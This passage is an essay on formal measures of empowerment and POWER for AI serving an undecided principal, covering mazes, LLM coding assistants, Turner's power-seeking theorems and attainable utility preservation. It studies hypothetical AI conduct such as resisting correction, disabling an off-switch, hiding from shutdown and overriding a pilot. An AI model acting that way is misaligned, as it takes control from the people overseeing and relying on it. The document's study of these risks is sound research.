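| Acquires A | Any of four outcomes, but half of all attempts fail | 1 bit |
| Acquires B | Either of two outcomes, reliably | 1 bit |
| Acquires C | Any of 16 outcomes, reliably | 4 bits |
| Does nothing | Any of four outcomes, but 60% of attempts fail | 0.8 bits |

An AI that maximized its principal's empowerment would acquire C, although A dominates C for all four goals. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a program that maximizes empowerment will not look for the state somebody wants unless that state is highly empowered. The tie between A and B depends on the table's assumption that the principal cannot fail with B. If the principal could also fail on purpose, and the failure counted as a third outcome, B's empowerment would rise to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while A's would stay at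 1.

### A maze and its horizon

The best-known demonstration uses a maze of 10 by 10 squares, with walls between some of them. At each step the agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay still, and it observes only its own position. It has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, many of which end on the same square. Salge and colleagues report that empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits across the maze. This means that within five steps the agent can reach 11 squares from the worst starting squares and 46 from the best, compared with 61 on an open plain.

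Squares with high empowerment also tend to be close, on average, to every other square in the maze, so a calculation that covers only five steps can identify good starting points for journeys of any length. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how generally this holds. If a gate to a much larger maze stood six steps away, a five-step calculation would not take it into account.

The score depends heavily on the number of steps, known as the horizon. With a horizon of one step, a prisoner in the middle of a cell three squares wide scores the same as somebody in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can get from any square in the maze to any other, so every square scores the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. The same problem could affect a very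 capable AI that plans far ahead for its principal, since the more the two can achieve from anywhere, the less the measure distinguishes between positions.

A long horizon also takes a lot of computation, since ten steps in the maze already allow almost ten million sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, save time by examining only a random sample of sequences. This works well in worlds without chance but makes the agent's behaviour partly random.

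When a principal is undecided, the choice of horizon also favors some of the wishes they might turn out to have over others. Suppose one holding offers 64 ways to spend the coming year and nothing afterwards, while another offers four ways to spend the coming year and 1,000 in ten years' time. At a one-year horizon, the first has 6 bits of empowerment and the second has 2, but at a ten-year horizon the first has none and the second has about 10. Somebody who turns out to be seriously ill would want the first, and no fact about the holdings settles which horizon an AI should use.

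### What counts as a different outcome

In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a single box on an endless grid. An agent that can push the box but observes only its own position has 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment everywhere, as if the box did not exist. If the agent also observes where the box is, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the measure now counts some 221 combinations of the agent's position and the box's that it can bring about. The agent could already push the box, so the increase comes only from the designer's choice to include the box's position in what the agent observes.

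A designer who wants to measure a person's empowerment likewise has to list what the person's actions might affect. If the list includes bank balances and buildings but not friendships, an AI could leave a person it serves friendless without lowering their measured empowerment. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because it lets in trivial things. The 2005 companion paper gives the example of whether turning a page with the left hand counts as a different outcome from turning it with the right.

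Suppose a reader can open a booklet at any of eight pages. If outcomes differ only by page, the reader's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the hand that turns the page also counts, there are 16 outcomes and 4 bits. Doubling the number of pages to 16 instead would also add one bit. Because the measure is a logarithm, any independent choice between two things adds as much as doubling the number of other outcomes the person can bring about.

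The same thing can reverse the ranking in the three-holdings example. Suppose B comes with a choice of red or blue labels, and the record includes their colour. B now has four outcomes and 2 bits, which puts it ahead of A. With four separate labels to colour, it would have 32 outcomes and 5 bits and would overtake C, even though the principal could still achieve only goals 1 and 2. A sensible designer would leave the labels out, but that requires a judgement about goals, namely that no principal will care about label colours.

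Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv count only the outcomes that the agent itself perceives. If a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular brain cell fire, but the patient never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The rule is definite, and reasonable for an animal. However, it still counts trivial details, such as which hand a reader is using, because the reader can feel the difference. They note that a creature living in darkness that could produce a flash, and had eyes to see it, would gain empowerment from the flash whether or not it was useful. The rule also leaves out effects that people may care about but never perceive, such as what happens to their grandchildren.

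When a quantity varies continuously, the number of outcomes depends on how finely it is divided. Someone who can set a room to any temperature between 10 and 30 degrees has 21 outcomes, or 4.4 bits, if a thermometer records whole degrees, and 201 outcomes, or 7.7 bits, if it records tenths. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that without noise the number of bits can grow without limit. Real instruments are noisy, so the figure stays finite, but it still depends on the resolution. They propose that researchers report the resolution and hold it fixed whenever they compare two systems. This makes comparisons repeatable but not neutral, because a fixed resolution of a tenth of a degree gives a great deal of weight to control over temperature differences that nobody could feel.

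Empowerment also depends on which actions the measure includes. In the 2014 experiments, Salge, Glackin and Polani let agents rebuild a world of blocks to raise their own empowerment, and agents with different bodies left differently shaped worlds behind. They compare this to human ruins, whose stairs and doors fit human bodies. An AI that assumed an average human body might fill its principal's house with stairs, which would be a poor choice if the principal later needed a wheelchair.

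### Do long-term goals converge on options?

A defender of empowerment can grant all this and reply that, over a long enough period, the details stop mattering. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, makes this argument on the forum LessWrong. Cannell starts from instrumental convergence. If most long-term goals share the same intermediate aims, an AI could skip the difficult job of learning people's values and simply increase their empowerment. In the notation used earlier, he claims that

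the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ V(wₜ), as γ approaches 1

where wₜ is the state of the world at time t, P is the person's empowerment in that state, and V is its value by the person's own goals. When γ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Cannell adds that human values change over time and that nobody can predict how, so any detailed model of them will go wrong by ever larger amounts. In his view, this makes empowerment a safer target than a guess about what people will want, and the case is much like that of an undecided principal.

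The idea had some experimental support. Cannell describes work by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained an artificial assistant to increase the number of states that another agent, the "leader", could reach, without telling the assistant what the leader wanted. The assistant learned to open a door for the leader and, if it looked far enough ahead, to step aside so that the leader could collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it looked less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because entering would have left the leader with fewer places to go.

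Blocking the tunnel is a small example of the objection most of Cannell's critics made. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates people's final goals, such as truth, friendship, fun and kittens, from the power they would gather to achieve them. An AI that wants people to be powerful shares their interest in gathering power but not in using it. Suppose a principal can still follow any of eight paths in life, which is 3 bits. They choose to give away their money and enter a monastery, which leaves two paths, or 1 bit. An AI that scores the remaining options will count the choice as a loss of 2 bits, however much it meant to the principal, and will have a reason to prevent it. Byrnes adds that the AI would have a reason to change people so that they no longer wanted to use their power at all. The time to use it might never come,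 since it can always be saved for later.

Cannell replied that the AI could have a deadline. If its task is to maximize people's empowerment in 2048, what they do with it in 2049 will not affect its objective. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the specific problem. However, someone would have to pick the year, and people who want things before then would be worse off than people who can wait. The AI would also have no reason to make the options last much beyond the deadline unless the measure's horizon extended that far.

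Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's post, compared a person's changing values to water running downhill from many places into the same ocean, where its starting point is lost. He argued that an AI that cared only about power could turn a kind person, a sadist and a paperclip-maximizer into the same power-seeker. Cannell answered that an AI optimizing for a person's long-term empowerment has no incentive to change their long-term goals, and that it must preserve their identity for empowering them to make sense. Steiner thought this made identity a constraint that the AI would satisfy with as little effort as possible while changing everything else. The disagreement is about what counts as the same person, which the formula for empowerment does not define.

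Byrnes also objected that people want many things for their own sake. Curiosity and friendship often make people more powerful, which may be why evolution favoured them, but people do not value their friends as a means to power. He imagined a system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. An AI maximizing empowerment might install it and remove people's feelings of friendship, which would then be a waste of effort. Cannell expected most of what people enjoy to survive. He argued that fun and social status are themselves largely forms of empowerment, and that a cautious definition of humanity would stop the AI from changing people too much.

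A commenter, JenniferRM, raised the hardest case. After 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she might decide she had had enough and wish to die. Death reduces empowerment to zero, because no action then makes any difference. Cannell accepted that an AI optimizing only for her empowerment would never want her to give up, but he argued that a perfectly aligned AI would not want it either, since most suicidal wishes come from suffering and most people would rather have the suffering removed. JenniferRM replied that if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want, the design had failed. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell conceded that the convergence "clearly doesn't converge for suicidal agents", so there is at least one goal the argument does not cover.

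Milder cases have the same structure. Passengers on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree choose to have fewer options for a while. The commenter who gave these examples also cited an experiment by Du and colleagues in which a software copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to "override the pilot and focus only on hovering in the air", because a craft in the air can still go anywhere. Cannell blamed the settings and the shortness of the game, arguing that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work ahead on the ground. That may be right about spacecraft, but it does not help with a goal that permanently uses up options.

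Cannell agreed that an AI optimizing purely for people's empowerment would always sacrifice short-term pleasures to long-term options. He wrote that empowerment is "only a good bound of the long term component of utility functions", which is why his title contains the word "almost". For the short term, he would have the AI learn what people actually value, and perhaps also how heavily they discount the future. Byrnes suspected that if the AI learned these things well enough, the empowerment part would become unnecessary. The concession matters for an undecided principal because the discount rate determines when to stop saving and start spending, and the AI would have to learn that rate from someone who has not yet made up their mind.

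Channel capacity has another problem even if everyone agrees on what counts as an outcome. It measures how many results a person's actions could produce, regardless of whether the person knows which action produces which result. Cannell himself observed that some series of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation would treat that money as already theirs. A commenter added that an AI could seat its principal at a machine that scrambled everything they did and used the output to decide the fate of the universe. The principal's empowerment would be enormous, but they would have no idea how to get anything they wanted. Cannell thought that a realistic measure should count only outcomes the person could feasibly work out how to reach, and that any powerful AI would need such a measure for its own planning anyway.

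### Empowerment as a training objective

Until recently, researchers had tried to increase human empowerment mainly in small simulated worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants based on large language models. These assistants often write a long block of code that goes wrong at the first point where the programmer had something else in mind. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

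Calculating channel capacity over every program somebody might write is not feasible, so they used predictability as a stand-in. They took programs that people had written, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate the probability of what came next. From there they kept the longest passage that satisfied

−log₂ p(passage) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. If η were 3, for example, the passage would need a probability above one in eight. They then trained the assistant to write that passage and nothing further. Code that almost anyone would have written next carries few of the programmer's decisions, so handing it to the assistant costs the programmer little control.

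In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. In a separate test, a language model stood in for the programmer on difficult coding problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistants than with assistants trained by ordinary imitation.

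These are good results for an assistant that never learns what its user is trying to build. But the programmers knew what they were trying to build, so the study does not test whether the assistant helps people who are still undecided. The threshold and the language model also replace the list of outcomes in the original definition. Code counts as a decision only if the model assigns it a low probability, so people who program in a conventional way probably get longer suggestions than people who don't. The programmers also did not have to compete with anyone, whereas in some shared worlds that Salge and colleagues review, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses some.

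Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use empowerment to evaluate AI agents without writing a test for each ability. They estimate how much an agent's actions reveal about the states it reaches later. Because they use the actions the agent actually takes, they measure the control it exercises, not the most it could exercise. They checked the method on language models moving around a small grid and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 possible positions, where they could also calculate the true figure. The estimates ranked situations much as the true figure did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents with higher empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks.

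Their agents read and write ordinary language, so the problem of how to divide states arises again. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a program that counts distinct strings counts them as two. When Song and colleagues randomly reworded the descriptions, direct counting became much less accurate, while their method was hardly affected. It uses a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings, and so treats the two descriptions as nearly the same state. This is clearly correct in a grid, but in a conversation the method might also treat "I forgive you" and "it's fine" as nearly the same, and some people would care very much about the difference.

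Earlier work by Myers and colleagues gives the reason for expecting empowerment to track general ability. They showed that if rewards are spread uniformly across the states of the world, an agent's empowerment sets a lower limit on its average expected reward. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about goals, that each state is equally likely to be the one somebody wants, and it changes if someone divides the states differently.

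## POWER: averaging over possible goals

Turner and colleagues build an assumption about goals into the definition of their measure, whereas Myers and colleagues needed one only to connect empowerment with reward. Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It is the average of how well an agent could do at each of many possible goals. For an undecided principal this looks close to the right quantity, since the principal will end up with some goal and nobody yet knows which.

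### A measure written as a warning

Turner and colleagues defined POWER to clarify an argument about the dangers of AI, not to give an AI something to maximize. Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, possibly over people. Others, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, suspected that this projected human instincts onto machines. To prove anything either way, Turner and colleagues needed an exact definition of power. With it they showed that power-seeking does not require human-like instincts, because in many environments the layout of the options alone makes seeking power the best policy for most goals.

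They conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also admit that their theory could help someone build an AI that disempowers people. In a doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most of the goals it might have conflict with ours. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner thought that if an AI graded every outcome it could bring about and picked the best, only a very small set of objectives would keep it from causing a catastrophe.

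An AI that gathered POWER for its principal would therefore be using a measure of danger as its target. This might be acceptable because the principal's POWER would rise, not the AI's. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which game characters were helpful when they maximized a person's empowerment and adversarial when they minimized it. Those experiments used empowerment rather than POWER, though, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks POWER for itself takes it away from others.

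### From optimal value to POWER

One prominent view in philosophy is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues express this by averaging optimal value, written here as V*(s, R), over a probability distribution D on possible reward functions.

The plain average needs correcting before it can serve as a measure of control. It includes the reward of the state the agent is in now, which the agent can no longer change. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Somebody who receives a reward of 1 at every step collects 2 in total if γ is ½ and 100 if γ is 0.99, without having any more control in the second case. Turner and colleagues therefore define

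POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward and leaves the future rewards γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. The weights γ, γ², … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent can get from the next step onwards, with earlier steps counting for more. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

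The mountain hut from the first section shows the effect. Suppose D contains only the goal of being at the hut, and γ is ½, so that (1 − γ)/γ is 1. Somebody at the hut has an optimal value of 2, and subtracting the reward of 1 for already being there gives a POWER of 1. Somebody one step away has an optimal value of 1 and no reward yet, so their POWER is also 1. The two are equal because both can be at the hut from the next step on. Somebody two steps away has a POWER of ½.

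With a wider D, the number of options begins to matter. Turner and colleagues often use a distribution that gives each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of n such rewards is n/(n + 1). An agent stuck in one state forever therefore has a POWER of 1/2, an agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has 2/3, and one with three such options has 3/4. POWER is higher for agents with more options because one of them is more likely to suit whatever goal turns up. Each new option adds less than the last. Doubling the number of outcomes always adds one bit of empowerment, but going from 16 outcomes to 32 raises POWER only from 0.94 to 0.97.

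An option also counts for less if the agent cannot keep it. Suppose an agent can stay in one state forever, but must return to it after each brief visit to a second state. A very impatient agent scores almost 2/3, because it cares only about the next step and can spend that step in either state. A very patient agent scores about 0.58, because it can spend only half its time in the second state even when it prefers that state.

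Reversible moves change POWER only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can go from one state to another and back, in one step each way, Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An AI tracking its principal's POWER would therefore measure little change if it sold a house it could buy back, but it would measure a loss if it felled an old forest, because that would put many outcomes out of reach.

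Turner and colleagues see this treatment of time as an advantage over empowerment. In one small environment they describe, an agent's n-step empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it never converges as the horizon lengthens, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1. They also compare two worlds in which an agent can reach equally many states at every horizon. In the first, the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. In the second, the choice of stop restricts the choice of destination. Empowerment is the same in both worlds, but POWER is higher in the first whenever the rewards of states are drawn independently from the same distribution.

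Someone still has to choose the discount rate γ, and that choice favours some principals over others, as the choice of horizon does for empowerment. Suppose one holding offers 64 outcomes at the next step and a single fixed outcome at every later step, while another offers four outcomes at the next step and then a choice of 1,000 outcomes that last. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the first holding has more POWER than the second when γ is below about 0.27 and less when it is above.

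### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on D. If D contains only a reward function that values shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. To say that some positions really offer more control than others, they had to find a claim that holds for any D.

The method is to keep the same set of rewards and vary which state gets each one. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, a single state that lasts forever, or enter a room with two states, x and y, and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. In two of them, shutdown gets the 5 and is the best choice. In the other four, x or y gets the 5, so entering the room is best.

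Shutdown cannot be better than the room under a majority of assignments, because each assignment that favours shutdown can be paired with one that favours the room, and no two assignments that favour shutdown share a partner. The pairing exchanges the rewards of shutdown and x, which moves the highest reward into the room and makes the room better. This works because the room contains a copy of shutdown, meaning that exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after shutdown into something it could do in the room.

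The general result has the same form. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that result from reassigning D's rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most distributions if, whatever D one starts from,

the number of distributions in the orbit of D that give s more POWER ≥ the number that give s′ more POWER

They prove that this holds at every discount rate whenever the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′. An option here is a whole pattern of visits to states over time, and the proof can ignore any pattern that is not uniquely best for any goal. If s has an additional option that is uniquely best for some goal, the same claim with s and s′ swapped is false. When D treats all states alike, as it does when rewards are independent and uniform, reassigning rewards among states leaves D unchanged. The orbit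 then contains only D, so s has at least as much POWER as s′ under D itself.

The same kind of swap shows that, under certain conditions, taking the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If moving left leads into a ghost and ends the game, while other directions leave thousands of lasting outcomes within reach, most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

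"Most" in these theorems means most reassignments, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems also compare only two positions at a time. The distributions that rank one room above shutdown may differ from those that rank a larger room above the first, so the theorems do not establish that most distributions rank all three in that order.

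### When more POWER is a detour

An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a position from which an agent can reach three lasting outcomes, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, the POWER of these positions is 3/4 and 2/3, respectively. The first action is nevertheless optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the second for the other two thirds. An agent that wants one of the two shared outcomes does better to head for it directly than to go through the position with more options.

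The two figures differ because POWER averages how much is gained under each goal, while a count of optimal actions records only which action is best for each goal. The agent in the example also knows its goal before it moves. An undecided principal is more like a traveller who has not chosen a destination and so has good reason to wait at a railway junction. The counterexample matters once the principal has decided, because an AI still seeking POWER might take them to the junction when they only want to go home.

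### Scoring the three-holdings example

In the three-holdings example, each holding leads in one step to a lasting outcome. The factor (1 − γ)/γ then cancels, and POWER equals the expected reward of the best available choice at any discount rate. The table scores each holding under four distributions. The first gives each outcome an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The other three include only the four goals, each worth 1 if attained and 0 if not, and differ in how likely the principal is to adopt each goal.

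| What the AI does | Independent uniform rewards | Goals equally likely | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires A | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acquires B | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Acquires C | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the uniform column, B scores 2/3 because the principal picks the better of two outcomes, and C scores 16/17 because they pick the best of 16. With A, the principal aims at the best of four outcomes, which has an expected reward of 4/5, but half the time they get "nothing", whose expected reward is 1/2:

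½ × 4/5 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.65

The failures contribute 0.25 of A's score because, under a uniform distribution over outcomes, the principal is at least as likely to want failure as any of the goals.

When D contains only the four goals, C drops to last place. A scores 0.5 under any weighting because it gives the same chance at every goal. B's score is the combined weight of goals 1 and 2, so B beats A exactly when the principal is more likely than not to adopt one of those two goals. No weighting can put C or doing nothing ahead of A, because A dominates both and averaging preserves dominance. Part of the ranking is therefore the same for every D over these goals, but the rest depends on which D is chosen.

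The theorem about most distributions does not apply to A and B, because every option in A is an even gamble, every option in B is a certainty, and no exchange of labels turns one into the other. It does apply to B and C, since C's 16 outcomes contain a copy of B's two, but it gives the wrong answer for this principal. The example has 21 final outcomes: the four goals, the 16 patterns and "nothing". There are 5,985 ways to choose which four of the 21 the principal might want. If the four are equally likely, C has more POWER than B in 5,716 of these cases, the two tie in 216, and B has more in only 53. The principal's actual four goals are among the 53. An AI that knew nothing about its principal would have good grounds for choosing C, which would leave the principal with something useless.

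### The case for a broad distribution

POWER is useful because, with the right D, it estimates what an undecided principal should care about. Suppose the AI hands the principal a position, and the principal then settles on a goal R and pursues it as well as possible. Before the goal is known, the expected value of that position is the average of V*(s, R), weighted by how likely each goal is. This is standard reasoning under uncertainty, and an AI following it needs no separate theory of resources. Turner's dissertation similarly treats an AI that does not yet know its objective as one that should maximize its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

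On this view, a broad D reflects the AI's ignorance of what its principal wants. An AI that gave all the weight to one goal would be acting as if it knew, and it could sell off everything that goal did not require. A broad distribution gives it a reason to keep things that might matter. Among distributions that confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, the independent uniform one has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond the range itself.

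But we are rarely that ignorant about a principal's goals. Most people want health and company, and hardly anyone wants one particular arrangement of atoms in a distant rock, yet independent uniform rewards weight both kinds of wish equally. An AI could use a narrower D that covers what human beings might plausibly come to want, but it would have to base that distribution on something, such as surveys, history or its designers' opinions. Any goal missing from the source would also be missing from D, and the measure would not protect a principal who came to hold that goal.

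As with the equal-benefit test, someone also has to choose the units for each goal. In the equal-weights column, A and B tie at 0.5. If the rewards for goal 3 are doubled, so that achieving it counts as 2, A's score rises to 0.625 and B's stays at 0.5. The AI would then choose A, although goal 3 is no more likely than before. Requiring every goal to run from 0 to 1 amounts to deciding that success matters equally whatever the goal is.

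Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses an abstract model of decision-making to reach a similar view, that ranking options by how much power they give sometimes requires substantive information about an agent's final goals. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may predict little. Pairs like A and B illustrate the difficulty, because ranking them requires information about goals that an undecided principal has not yet supplied.

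### What counts as a state

POWER under independent uniform rewards also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state in the original shutdown example with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. The states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms, so Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

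An agent in a single shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, and one in a room with two states has a POWER of 2/3. An agent in a Dreamland with three states has a POWER of 3/4, although an outside observer would see only an inactive machine.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If capable agents would enter Dreamland, people could make them harmless by building one. If the agents would instead treat its many similar states as one, then they do not value states independently, and the number of states does not predict what they will do. Thorstad favours the second answer. It is also the right one for a principal, because a choice between similar states, such as which sheep to count, would not make them feel much freer.

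A finer description can even remove every difference between positions. Suppose the state records all the actions the agent has ever taken, and the model gives the agent the same number of available actions everywhere, including after shutdown, where they have no effect. Every position then leads to an identically branching tree of new states. With independent uniform rewards, all positions have the same POWER, shutdown included. A modeller who wants POWER to distinguish a rich position from a poor one has to leave such details out, and that choice amounts to a view about which differences could matter to someone. (Colouring B's labels has the same effect as it did on empowerment, and for the same reason.)

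Turner and colleagues' theorems do not require independent rewards, but their results depend on which states are listed. The orbit of D consists of the distributions obtained by permuting the listed states, so changing the list changes the orbit and possibly the majority.

### Optimal agents and real ones

Optimal value assumes an agent that never makes a mistake. The theorems therefore apply to optimal agents, although they were motivated by a worry about AI systems that people train. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

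Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls part of this difficulty the "wise fool problem". Arguments about catastrophe involve an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, but the agent is often modeled with simple reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that psychologists regard as a badly incomplete account of human thought. A more sophisticated agent might weigh the reasons for and against accepting shutdown, and it is unclear why the number of alternative states should affect its decision.

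Turner and Tadepalli had already tried in 2022 to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They examined decision-making procedures ranging from optimal to random and found that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the agent to different outcomes. If outcomes that require power are more numerous, most settings will direct a retargetable agent towards them, even if it is far from optimal. They speculated that the same would hold for advanced AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they had proved.

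Another of Thorstad's objections would apply even to perfect agents. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would recommend something else. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the crimes, but the person doesn't help her by luck, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not make a crime more likely. To predict behaviour from a count of reward functions, one has to show that training could easily have produced the rearranged values.

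This seems right as a criticism of the inference from "most reward functions" to "most AI systems". It does not show that training will reliably produce good values, and the comparison with a decent person assumes that training will do fairly well at this. The theorems cannot settle that question either way.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems are about the wrong kind of power. POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that seeks it might be trying to save the whales. An agent that regarded shutdown as the best outcome could seek POWER by shutting itself down. The definition doesn't require an agent to take control from others, although when there are several agents, one agent's gain may be another's loss. This breadth is an advantage for an AI that serves an undecided principal, because the principal might also have a goal like saving the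 whales.

Turner later criticized the work as well. The paper treats a reward function as a representation of what an agent wants, which Turner now considers a serious misconception about how training works. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that adjusts an AI's internal workings during training, more like the size of a correction than a goal, and the trained AI need not care about it. Turner also regrets the focus on optimal policies. Another researcher had objected that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and had little to do with actual agents. Turner defended the theorems as a useful simplification at the time, but years later accepted the objection and wrote that failing to listen had made the work much less valuable. Turner still thinks the theorems offer something interesting about the internal goals that an AI might plan with.

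Most of these criticisms concern predictions about AI, and they matter less if POWER describes the position of a human principal, who has goals or will have them. But the assumption of optimal action is also a problem for a principal, because optimal value, like empowerment, counts a winning choice of lottery numbers as available even if nobody knows the numbers. Turner and colleagues raise the lottery problem in an appendix and propose a variant of POWER that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about.

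In their example, an agent faces an astronomically large number of actions. If it goes left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With independent uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, ordinary POWER is higher for going right, at 3/4 compared with 2/3 for going left. An agent that has not found the two rare actions will get the third outcome if it goes right, so the variant is only 1/2 for that direction and is higher for going left.

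To use the variant, an AI would need to know what its principal would do, and how competently, for each goal they might adopt. This would be hard for an AI that doesn't yet know what the principal wants, but it would correct an important error, which is counting outcomes the principal doesn't know how to produce. In the three-holdings example, suppose the principal knows how to produce only two of C's 16 patterns. C's score under uniform rewards then falls from 0.94 to 0.67, the same as B's. The AI could raise it back to 0.94 by teaching the principal how to produce the other 14, without acquiring anything new.

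## Attainable utility and the number of goals a person can reach

An AI could keep a short list of sample goals and check how well it could do at each one, whereas POWER averages over a distribution of all possible goals. The hope is that preserving the AI's ability to achieve the sample goals will also preserve its ability to achieve the goal that people eventually settle on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) based a method on this hope in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, and Turner wrote the later paper on POWER partly to find out why the method worked.

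"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" describes designers who give an AI a goal, watch it make a mistake and then correct the goal. A factory robot with a badly written goal might break expensive equipment before anyone steps in, and the corrected goal is then of little use. The robot should therefore keep its ability to pursue the goal it will receive later, without knowing what that goal is. An AI with an undecided principal is in nearly the same position, except that the principal will need the ability to pursue the later goal.

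### A penalty for changing what is possible

Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a particular goal if it started pursuing it now. Write Q(s, a, R) for the most value an agent can get under reward function R if it takes action a in state s and pursues R as well as possible from then on. The method, called attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty(a) = the average, over the auxiliary goals R, of |Q(s, a, R) − Q(s, nothing, R)|

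The auxiliary goals are the sample, and designers can generate them at random. The AI maximizes the reward for its task minus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. The 2019 version adds up the changes instead of averaging them, then divides the total by what the AI could attain by doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the rewards.

The vertical bars mean that gains count against the AI as much as losses do. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of the idea, gives an example of each. Painting some cars pink changes little, but filling the universe with pink cars has a large impact because it leaves almost nothing for any other goal. Inventing a powerful, widely applicable algorithm also has a large impact because it puts the AI in a better position to achieve almost every goal.

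Turner and colleagues had another reason for penalizing gains. Suppose people will switch a robot off if it does nothing. Once off, it cannot pursue any goal, so hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility for nearly all goals. If the penalty covered only losses, the robot could hide without being penalized.

### One random goal was often enough

The researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds, each designed around a mistake the agent could make. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. The other mistakes were bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, hit the person and disabled the switch. An agent that planned nine steps ahead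 under the full penalty avoided all five mistakes. When the researchers penalized only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch, as they had predicted.

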